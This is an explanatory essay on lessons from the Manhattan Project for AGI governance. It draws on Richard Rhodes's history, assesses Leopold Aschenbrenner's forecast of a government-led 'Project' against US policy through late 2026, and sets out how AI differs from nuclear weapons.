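# Lessons from the Manhattan Project for AGI strategy and governance

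## What was the Manhattan Project, and what does Richard Rhodes draw from it for AI?

The Manhattan Project was the secret US wartime programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs. Its engineers built factories in Tennessee and Washington State to make the explosive material, and its physicists designed the weapons at a laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. People who build and govern advanced AI often compare their position with that of the project's scientists and engineers. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, and superintelligence, which would be much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many of them know the wartime story from a single book, *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) by the American historian Richard Rhodes, whose views on AI are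 much less familiar than his history.

### From fission to Hiroshima

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, split uranium atoms; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch work out what has happened |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter to President Roosevelt, prepared by the physicist Leo Szilárd, on the prospect of a uranium bomb |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Britain, calculate that a bomb needs only a small lump of uranium-235 |
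| December 1941 | After two slow years of committee work, Washington commits itself to a full effort |
| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes command |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago runs the first nuclear reactor |
| Spring 1943 | Los Alamos opens under Robert Oppenheimer |
| 16 July 1945 | The Trinity test in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | US aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

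A neutron that enters a nucleus of uranium-235 can split it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If every fission causes two more, the number of fissions doubles each generation, and Rhodes estimates that the Hiroshima explosion took eighty generations. That would split about 2^81, or 2.4 × 10^24, atoms in total, which is a little under a kilogram of uranium. The chain reaction dies out unless there is enough material in one place, an amount physicists call the critical mass. But only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, and no chemical process can separate it from the rest. Most of the project's money and labour therefore went into separating uranium-235 by other means, and into reactors that turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, an artificial element that also works in a bomb.

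The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, almost 1 percent of US GDP at the time, according to Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak in Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023). That percentage compares the total cost with a single year's GDP. The spending was spread over several years, and the figure usually given for the peak year is about 0.4 percent. Barak counts more than 100,000 employees, while Rhodes speaks of 600,000 people, including construction crews. Most likely, the smaller number is the workforce at one time and the larger one is everyone who ever worked on the project.

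Much of the project's expense came from haste. Barak notes that whenever the managers had to choose between approaches, they pursued all of them in parallel, and whenever they could save either money or time, they saved time. They were short of copper for the magnets that separated uranium, so they borrowed 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. Groves had concrete poured for factories before he knew what machines they would hold. Rhodes thinks the bombs might have come too late for the war without Oppenheimer, but would not have been built at all without Groves.

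### The book's AI readers

Rhodes is not a scientist, and he took one college course in "physics for poets". To write *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, he read the original nuclear physics papers from the 1890s to 1939 and interviewed the surviving bomb-makers. The book won a Pulitzer Prize. He did not know it had a following in AI until May 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him during the interview published as *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*.

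Patel drew most of the parallels in that conversation. AI developers had found that a model's performance improves in a regular way as they increase its size, its training data and its compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run it), a pattern they call scaling laws. Patel likened these laws to the early hints of nuclear energy. He said that extending the curve by two more orders of magnitude leads to something that looks like human-level intelligence, and that AI researchers "must be at page 400 in their minds" of the bomb's history. He also called Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, "the Szilárd of AI", after the man who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. OpenAI is one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Fortune (2026) recounts that Sutskever resigned in May 2024 in a dispute over safety priorities.

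Patel credited Sutskever with training "a neural network called ImageNet", but ImageNet is a collection of labelled pictures. The network was AlexNet, which Sutskever built with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton in 2012. It is only loosely comparable to Szilárd's chain reaction. Szilárd had an idea but no experiment, and he spent years looking for the reaction in the wrong elements. AlexNet was a working result whose implications people then argued about, so it is closer to Hahn and Strassmann's experiment in Berlin.

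Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier lab Anthropic, also admires Szilárd and has said that he identifies with him. Cory Weinberg, who visited Rhodes in 2026 for The Information, reports that Anthropic's employee book club ordered 100 copies of the book and hosted Rhodes for a talk. In his report on lessons from the development of the atomic bomb, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this history is worth studying because nobody can yet study the effects of future technologies, and the bomb is a well-documented case of a transformative one. Interest in the history grew after Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted a new Manhattan Project for AI. *Notes on Dark Sun* instead recommends Rhodes's later book on the hydrogen bomb, on the grounds that it is closer to a period in which rivals scale up a technology they already have.

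### Would somebody have built it anyway?

Rhodes told Patel that he thinks the bomb was "essentially inevitable" and would have just taken longer to develop without the Second World War. Fission was public knowledge from early 1939, through journals and newspaper headlines, and any good physicist could see how much energy it released. A student told Rhodes that Oppenheimer had a rough drawing of a bomb on his blackboard within a week of the news reaching Berkeley. Scientists in Britain, France, Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States all thought of the bomb independently.

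The war made the project urgent. Germans had discovered fission, Germany had first-rate physicists, and the Allies had no spy who could tell them how much progress those physicists had made. The German physicists had in fact made very little. They tried using graphite to slow the neutrons in a reactor, but didn't realize that impurities in it were absorbing the neutrons. They then turned to heavy water and never collected enough to run a reactor. An opinion piece in Common Dreams opposing a Manhattan Project for AI emphasizes that the German threat had largely gone by the time the American effort gathered momentum.

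Barak generalizes Rhodes's judgement. He argues that the cost of a given advance falls exponentially with time, so the advance goes from impossible to inevitable, and that the Manhattan Project built the bomb just as this shift was happening. Without the project, the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at once. He expects AGI to follow the same pattern. On this view, a pause makes little difference in the long run and may leave several companies or countries able to reach the same capability at about the same time.

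The history supports only part of that rule. Many people had the idea, and one government had built a bomb by 1945. But Barak also writes that "what can be built will be built", and Rhodes gives evidence against this. Swedish scientists told him they had been well on the way to a bomb and gave it up because a couple of Soviet hydrogen bombs would be enough to destroy their country. President Kennedy worried that there would be dozens of nuclear powers; there are nine. One determined government was enough to produce the first bomb, but bombs spread widely only if many governments decide to build them. Barak cites the same nine countries, though as proof that people can choose how to use a technology even when they cannot stop it from arriving.

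### The one who left

Patel asked Rhodes whether scientists who had joined the project out of fear of Hitler left once that fear was gone. Rhodes could name only one who did, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat. Rhodes said that Rotblat packed up in May 1945 when he heard that Germany had been defeated, and that Groves, afraid he would talk, threatened him with jail.

The date is wrong. Standard accounts have Rotblat leaving in late 1944. Walker gives the same date in a second interview, *Richard Rhodes — The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and Rhodes does not dispute it. Rotblat left because he learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme, not because it had lost the war. Fighting in Europe continued, and the Trinity test was still more than half a year away. Any colleague who had heard the same news had just as long to act on it.

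Rotblat and Rhodes disagree about why the other scientists stayed. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat put scientific curiosity first, then the hope of saving American lives by ending the war with Japan, then worry about careers. Rhodes told Walker he found this "rather cruel". One physicist he had interviewed lost a brother in the Battle of the Bulge, at about the time Rotblat was leaving, and from then on counted each day of delay in lives. Others held on to the hope Oppenheimer had given them when he recruited them, that the work would end this war and perhaps all war. Rhodes concedes that the physics interested them. He also says they knew the laboratory was keeping them out of the front line, which is a less flattering motive. Both men rely on memories several decades old, and Rhodes's come from people with a reputation to protect, so the order of the motives can't be settled. Neither explanation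 makes it likely that a large project will stop by itself when its original reason lapses.

Scientists also dissented in ways other than leaving. Lise Meitner refused to work on the bomb. According to Portside, the main effort had moved away from Chicago by 1943, and the scientists who remained there had time to try to influence how the government would use the weapon. Rotblat went into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences against nuclear arms. He and his colleagues received the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their Pugwash work, according to Scientific American.

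### A secret kept from the wrong people

Groves compartmentalised the factories, so each worker learned only what the job required. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, women controlled the magnetic separation of uranium by keeping a needle within a marked range, with no idea what they were making. The policy worked for routine tasks like this, but Oppenheimer argued that it would ruin a laboratory, where discoveries have to reach the colleagues who need them. Groves reluctantly let the scientists at Los Alamos talk freely among themselves, on condition that they worked behind barbed wire in a remote place.

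Rhodes marvelled to Patel that a workforce of 600,000 had kept the bomb secret throughout the war. In the same interview, he described a sketch of the plutonium bomb, with the dimensions of every shell in millimetres, that the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union from inside the project. He told Walker that Stalin had at least 20 or 30 spies in it. The project was therefore hidden from the American public but not from the country that would become the main rival. Even Harry Truman, who as a senator agreed not to inspect the plants, learned the full story only on becoming president. Barak makes the same point about secrecy in his own reading of the book, and adds that physicists in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had guessed at the project simply because their American colleagues stopped publishing. Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, where Groves had relaxed his rule. The openness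 that made the bomb possible probably also made a spy there more valuable than one at Oak Ridge.

It is less clear how much the spying helped, and Rhodes's own accounts conflict. He told Patel that without spies the Soviets would probably have taken no longer, but Barak takes from Rhodes's writing an estimate of about two years saved. In the interview, Rhodes relied on Soviet weapons designers he met in 1992, who said that by 1947 they had a design of their own with half the weight and twice the power of the American bomb. They had good reason to play down the spies' contribution. They also built an exact copy of the American bomb first, because Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the programme, knew that it worked and demanded a copy on pain of death. Stalin had suspected that the intelligence reports were American disinformation until Hiroshima. The most useful thing the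 Soviet leadership learned may have been that the bomb worked, which no security system could have hidden after August 1945.

### Foresight and unintended effects

Patel asked Rhodes what separated the physicists who predicted the bomb to the year from those who thought it impossible. Rhodes answered that scientists are on the whole bad at looking ahead, and that they care about the problem in front of them and have little interest in history or the future. His book describes some exceptions. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls saw that no structure could protect people from such a bomb and that the only defence would be the threat of replying in kind, which anticipated the theory of deterrence by five years. They also warned, in a passage that Common Dreams quotes, that the bomb would kill so many civilians that it was perhaps "unsuitable as a weapon". Experts badly misjudged how fast others could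 build a bomb. Barak points out that American officials greatly overestimated the time the Soviet Union would need; it tested a bomb in August 1949.

According to Rhodes, nobody planned the bomb's effect on war. Governments wanted the bomb to increase national power, but it "put a limit to national power" instead. As evidence, he cites deaths from war and genocide, which were about 15 million in 1943 and have stayed at one or two million a year since 1945. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using the nuclear weapons that could have flattened either country.

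The curve proves less than he makes of it, since almost any period looks peaceful beside 1943. He is also candid about the price. He told Walker of some 13 occasions in the Cold War when a nuclear exchange came close, and credited the escape to "dumb luck" and a few brave officers. Nor has the limit held everywhere. Since 1999, when Pakistan fought India over a border under cover of its new arsenal, governments have learned that nuclear weapons can shelter a conventional war, and Rhodes sees Vladimir Putin doing so in Ukraine. (He still believes in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 for international control.)

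Rhodes's main lesson from the bomb for AI is also about unintended consequences. He told Patel that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy", that laws should surround it, and that people had no idea what was coming. His later remarks were milder. He told Walker that the loudest reaction to AI was another moral panic, like those over novels, films and the comic books of his childhood. He took seriously a narrower danger, that people would no longer be able to tell lies from truth. In 2026, aged 89, he told The Information that the fear of a technology destroying the world has "come up every time", and that societies slowly surround each new machine with legal and moral controls until it becomes an ordinary human thing. He had said something similar to the book club at Anthropic, whose chief executive puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly"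 at 25 percent.

A technology can be transformative without being catastrophic, so these remarks do not contradict each other. But they show that Rhodes does not think his history of the bomb, which people in AI often cite as a warning, predicts what will happen with AI. He bases his confidence on coal and cars, which took decades to spread, and does not say what happens if the controls have to be ready in five years. When Walker asked how much thought he had given to AI, he said "a little," so his views on it deserve the weight of a well-read outsider's, a good deal less than his views on the bomb.

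### "A Manhattan Project for X"

People often call for a Manhattan Project for some goal, and Patel asked Rhodes whether the comparison made sense. Rhodes rejected it. People had used the phrase for cancer and much else, he said, but the bomb was "a very special problem" because "the basic science was in hand." Oppenheimer liked to say that nobody did any basic science between 1939 and 1945. Physicists of Nobel calibre worked as engineers on a 9,000-pound device with the precision of a Swiss watch. Rhodes also said that "nobody was starting a startup." The physicists worked for a government, in secret, and faced prison if they talked.

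On this account, the phrase fits a goal only if people already know the principle but haven't built the machine. Even the bomb may not have fit this description. Barak observes that when Washington approved the project, nobody had produced a chain reaction, and the world had only minuscule amounts of uranium-235 and plutonium. The British programme began with Frisch and Peierls's estimate that the critical mass was about a pound. Rhodes puts the true figure at roughly 125 pounds, more than a hundred times higher.

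The work was harder than "mostly engineering" suggests. In the spring of 1944, the first plutonium from the big reactors turned out to contain a second isotope that made it far too reactive for the planned design, which fired one piece into another down a gun barrel. The plutonium would have melted before the pieces met. Oppenheimer nearly resigned. The laboratory reorganised itself around implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium until it becomes critical. John von Neumann worked out much of the geometry, and Luis Alvarez invented a new kind of detonator to set off 32 points within a millionth of a second of one another.

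Rhodes's distinction still holds. In each of these cases, the physicists could use theory to work out what had gone wrong and what a solution would have to do. Barak finds no equivalent in AI. He wrote in 2023 that researchers could predict scores on particular tests in the near term, but not what a model would be able to do some years later or what its scores would mean in the real world. He complained that they were relying on opinion polls of scientists instead.

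Rhodes did not apply his test to AGI, but the disagreement would be over whether AGI needs new science. If more compute and steady refinement of known methods are enough, as Patel's page-400 readers suppose, the science is in hand and a vast engineering job remains. If AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, money and urgency will not produce it on a schedule. Rhodes's other point, that the Manhattan Project was not a startup, is easier to check against AI. The frontier labs are private companies with investors and customers, and several of them began as the kind of startup he was contrasting it with.

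## What does Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in "The Project", and has his forecast held?

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him as a researcher. He now runs an AI investment fund of the same name. Fortune (2025) attributes his rise to abundant capital, Silicon Valley's excitement about AGI and talk of an arms race with China.

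In the essay's chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner describes the AI labs as startups and argues that the US government will not let a startup build superintelligence. He expects a government-led effort instead, which he calls "The Project."

### What he predicts

Aschenbrenner says his main claim, that the government will take charge whether or not anyone wants it to, is "not normative, but descriptive". He expects The Project to be under way by "late 26/27/28", with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure location and a trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips being built at record speed. He expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly become more capable by doing AI research, by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

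Aschenbrenner expects a change of mind in Washington to set this off. Models keep improving in visible leaps, and scientists and executives come to agree that AGI is close. Then something frightens officials, perhaps a model that helps a novice make a bioweapon, one that hacks critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies are inside the labs. He compares this with early 2020, when the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows only weeks before the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects the response to AGI to be just as late, clumsy and large.

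He thinks the state might nationalise the labs, but that a smoother arrangement is more likely. The labs might work for the Pentagon under contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud-computing companies. Western labs would merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Congress would pay trillions for chips and power. Once the danger had passed, companies would be free to sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it turned its bomber technology into the 707 airliner.

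The US vaccine effort in 2020 is a precedent for a looser arrangement than this. The government paid drug companies in advance and left them separate, competing and privately owned.

### Why he thinks the government should do it

Aschenbrenner spends most of the chapter arguing that The Project is necessary, and he thinks espionage is almost a sufficient reason for it. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, so anyone who copies the file has the model. If Chinese intelligence made stealing the weights its top priority, he argues, a private company probably couldn't stop the theft. Researchers would need strict vetting, constant monitoring and a SCIF (a room built to keep secrets in), and the data centres would need physical protection that only a state can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the same case more bluntly, calling all the frontier labs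 "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party), but it concedes that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. The wartime precedent is discouraging, since Fuchs spied from inside a government laboratory.

Aschenbrenner also wants a lawful chain of command. He compares a chief executive who controls superintelligence to a private citizen with a nuclear arsenal, and thinks that executive could overthrow the government. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the US military, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says a chief executive could stage a coup without the lab's employees, because AI would have replaced most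 of them. This weakens his argument, because a largely automated army would also have fewer people who could refuse illegal orders, which is one of the checks he relies on.

He expects a year in which the safety situation changes every week. Tests of a new system might look ambiguous, and a three-month delay would help, but intelligence reports might indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Competing companies would struggle to slow down together, and he thinks regulators would be too slow to make what would resemble wartime decisions. He admits he isn't confident that a government would decide well.

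His last reason is that somebody would have to defend infrastructure against new kinds of attack after superintelligence arrives. They would also have to keep Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to hold other countries hostage.

These reasons support the forecast only if officials come to share them. Aschenbrenner is "sure" they will once they see that superintelligence is a matter of national security, but he gives little argument for this.

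### The history behind the forecast

Aschenbrenner models his account of how the government will come to take AGI seriously on the years 1939 to 1941. Other physicists mocked Szilárd's appeals for secrecy, and most scientists thought a bomb was a remote prospect until experiments changed their minds. After Einstein's letter, Washington set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which took months to give Fermi $6,000 for his research (about $135,000 today). Szilárd believed the authorities' slowness delayed the project by at least a year.

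Aschenbrenner gets one date wrong. He writes that the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and that the American committee then ignored the British report for months. March is roughly when the physicists became convinced. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, later recalled realising in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was inevitable. But the MAUD Committee, the British group studying the question, didn't finish its report until July, and Churchill gave his approval at the end of August. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, did lock the British papers in his safe. Still, the full American effort began about five months after the report was finished, rather than the nine months Aschenbrenner's dates suggest. The correction helps his argument a little, because it shows a government moving faster once it had an authoritative report.

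The Manhattan Project was a wartime programme, which makes it a weaker precedent for Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expects a crash programme even in peacetime, made urgent by competition with China. The hydrogen bomb is better evidence that this can happen. Truman ordered work on it to go ahead in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test and before the Korean War. But the government already owned the weapons laboratories by then, so he didn't have to take them from anyone.

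Aschenbrenner models relations with allies on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the bomb and not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. He would bring in Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for chips, and NATO countries for their industry. He models relations with other countries on Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, and on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons. Countries that agreed not to build superintelligence would share its peaceful benefits, and the United States would promise not to use it offensively against them.

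These arrangements worked less well than he implies. Congress, which had not known about the Quebec Agreement, ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain built its own bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, while Aschenbrenner's schedule leaves only a few years for an equivalent.

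Aschenbrenner concedes in footnotes that The Project would differ from the Manhattan Project in two ways. One is that it would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for an effort to build a weapon of mass destruction, since companies may make parts of nuclear weapons but never possess a finished one. The Manhattan Project also relied on companies, and DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant in Washington State for a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plant and the plutonium, while private shareholders might still own the labs in The Project.

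The other difference is that Aschenbrenner would not hide the effort from Congress, and he suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. He says that even the vice president did not know about the bomb, which was true of Truman but not of his predecessor, Henry Wallace, who sat on the small group that set atomic policy. Officials also briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944 because they needed money.

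### What Washington has done

The idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI reached Congress sooner than Aschenbrenner expected. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended such a programme to race for AGI. It proposed multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, close to the form he had described. Congress has not created the programme.

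President Trump used the same comparison in November 2025, when he signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. The order directs the Department of Energy, whose laboratories include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The mission is meant to speed up science in fields such as fusion and materials. It leaves AGI development with the companies, several of which are partners.

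The government came closest to compelling a lab in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. He ultimately chose the label instead of invoking the Act, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The dispute was about how the military could use existing models, and Hegseth did not ask to run Anthropic's research.

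By the autumn the government was seeking the companies' cooperation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use. Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that technology executives signed a separate one-page accord the same day. The accord is voluntary, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei was among the executives who met Trump, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes as a task force to coordinate federal policy and dealings with industry. The name is misleading, because "Super Intelligence" is now the official term for AI of every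 kind and the force is not building superintelligence.

None of the three major proposals on frontier AI in Congress has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it this month, they would not begin until mid-2028. Aschenbrenner doubted regulation because of this kind of delay.

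The alarming demonstrations have begun. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, are withholding their methods, and see no immediate threat to the public.

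This resembles the start of Aschenbrenner's story, but the companies still decide what to test and what to publish. In the Manhattan Project, the government controlled both.

| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Washington debates an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026–27 | Began early, with the commission's recommendation in November 2024 |
| Demonstrations of AI frighten officials | Begun; no crash programme has followed |
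| Leading labs merge, more or less voluntarily | No; they signed a joint accord and still compete |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | No |
| Democracies form a coalition to develop superintelligence | No |
| Core researchers move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028 | No public sign; the period has just begun |
| Superintelligence by 2030 | Open |

The political part of the essay has held up less well than the technical part. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions as of 21 May 2026, found that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts it examined had come true, had gained support or were on track. It also found that most of his political prescriptions were unfulfilled or had gone into reverse, and that export controls on chips had loosened. The US government has since tightened one of those controls. A new rule requires licences for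 advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

It is too early to judge the forecast, because its window runs to the end of 2028. A few hundred researchers could also move to a guarded site without the public knowing, as the physicists did in 1943. But Aschenbrenner expected the move to come with a merger of the leading labs and an appropriation of trillions of dollars, and nobody could hide either of those.

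### Is The Project inevitable?

States rarely take over a technology just because their armies depend on it. The US military needs electricity, steel, explosives and computers, but the government buys most of these from private industry. It keeps only the last steps of making a weapon secret, such as the design of a stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the supply chain the government controls. If AGI is a general-purpose technology that needs further equipment, data and military know-how before it becomes a weapon, the Pentagon can buy the model and keep only its own additions secret.

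The best reply is that a model's weights are unlike electricity, because a thief can carry them away. Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster of chips, and a rival who steals the weights skips that step. The government would then have a reason to guard the model itself, much as it guards enriched uranium. How strong that reason is depends on how much work it takes to turn a stolen model into a military advantage. In 2024 models needed a lot of extra software to carry out long tasks, which favoured the comparison with electricity. A model that can break into a hardened network by itself for $168 needs much less extra software, so the case for guarding it is stronger.

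Even then, the government may not need a single project. Under soft nationalisation, the state gradually gains control of private labs through contracts, rules and oversight, without owning them. It could start by placing officials in the labs and checking who their customers are, then require approval for large training runs, and eventually demand seats on the labs' boards. Each step could address a particular fear, and officials could stop when they were satisfied.

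Outright nationalisation would be far harder. Some of the leading labs belong to companies worth trillions of dollars, and officials would worry about destroying the competition that put American AI ahead. The law is an obstacle too. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

Events since 2024 look more like soft nationalisation than The Project, though the steps have been uneven and mostly voluntary. Aschenbrenner might answer that he never required government ownership, and that contracts with a few companies would count. But he also writes that the project will be governmental "in some form", which can be read so loosely that almost any large Pentagon contract would confirm his forecast. The merger and the secure site are the parts of the forecast worth testing, because soft nationalisation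 could happen without either.

The government may also act too late. If the first system to alarm officials can already do AI research, and several companies or countries are close to having one, taking over the leading lab would gain little time. The government could still seize the lab, but it would be rushing to contain the technology without any of the preparation Aschenbrenner hopes for.

Some people want nationalisation for different reasons from Aschenbrenner's. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued that oligarchs cannot be left holding "a weapon of mass destruction". Readers took this as a call for a bailout, so three days later he published *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* to clarify that he wants the American left to pursue expropriation. Like Aschenbrenner, he believes such a weapon does not belong in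 private hands, but he sees the companies' growing role in the security state as part of the danger, while Aschenbrenner wants to expand that role. Confiscation would conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes.

The administration is far from adopting either position. The vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

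### Aschenbrenner's view in November 2026

Aschenbrenner now expects superintelligence sooner. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he wrote that "full-on superintelligence" would arrive in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). He also reported that his fund had lost 65 percent in the third quarter, after borrowing to bet on AI shares, though it was still up 88.5 percent for the year to September. The loss shows that he took too much financial risk, but it is weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

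His main reason for the earlier date is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. According to 晓静's (2026) summary of the letter, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, he estimates that overall progress is already 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before, and he expects 2027 to bring roughly three years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. He also cites the evaluator METR, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

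His largest private investment is in Anthropic, and 晓静 reports that he expects the frontier labs' combined revenue to pass $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. The investment is compatible with The Project if the labs become contractors like Boeing, whose shareholders profit from its weapons, but it would be a poor one if the government took ownership of the labs for little compensation.

The new date leaves the government less time. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that officials would "dearly need" a couple of years before the intelligence explosion to secure the labs, prepare key people and build a working merged organisation. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, that period has already begun.

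## How does AI differ from nuclear weapons?

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to treat superintelligence much as it treated the atomic bomb, and some officials already talk that way. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons observes that people have likened AI to at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the nuclear comparison has prevailed. Both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could cause global harm. But they differ in at least six ways that matter to anyone planning a government programme or a treaty.

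### The bomb had a finish line

The Manhattan Project's engineers knew what they were trying to build, because the basic science was understood in 1942, and the Trinity test showed within seconds that they had built it. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, in that a state either has them or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. They argue that AI's value is continuous and depends on how well it performs.

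A government that won a race to build a particular AI model would have to keep developing better ones to stay ahead. By the time officials had moved a lab's researchers to a secure site, the lab's best model might be a generation old.

AI's generality also makes it harder to restrict without losing its benefits. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, so governments could restrict the ingredients of a bomb without disrupting most of the economy. They could also draw a fairly clear line between peaceful and military work. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so a country can agree to do neither and still have electricity. AI has no such line, because a model that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

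Bombs also kept improving, which weakens the contrast with AI. The first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima explosion. AI may also have a finish line. Kahn and Horowitz concede that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. Aschenbrenner, who thinks AGI is more like nuclear weapons than the internet, expects such an advantage. If he is right, a crash programme does have a target, but nobody can say in advance which training run will reach it.

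### Companies own the leading programmes

Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, or about 2.3 percent of a US GDP of roughly $32 trillion. That is nearly six times the share spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak year, which the Congressional Research Service (2009) put at 0.4 percent of GDP.

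That comparison overstates AI spending. The $740 billion covers everything the companies build, including Amazon's warehouses. Some of it is spent abroad, and two of the four figures are upper limits. But even if only half were for AI, the share would still be about three times the Manhattan Project's. The whole wartime programme cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars, perhaps $34 billion today, an amount the four companies will spend in less than three weeks.

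In 1942 only a government could pay for an atomic bomb. AI labs and their backers now have the money, but they lack the state's guards, intelligence and legal authority. Private funding could fall short, since Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in. If investors lose patience, public money will matter again, and officials could attach conditions to it.

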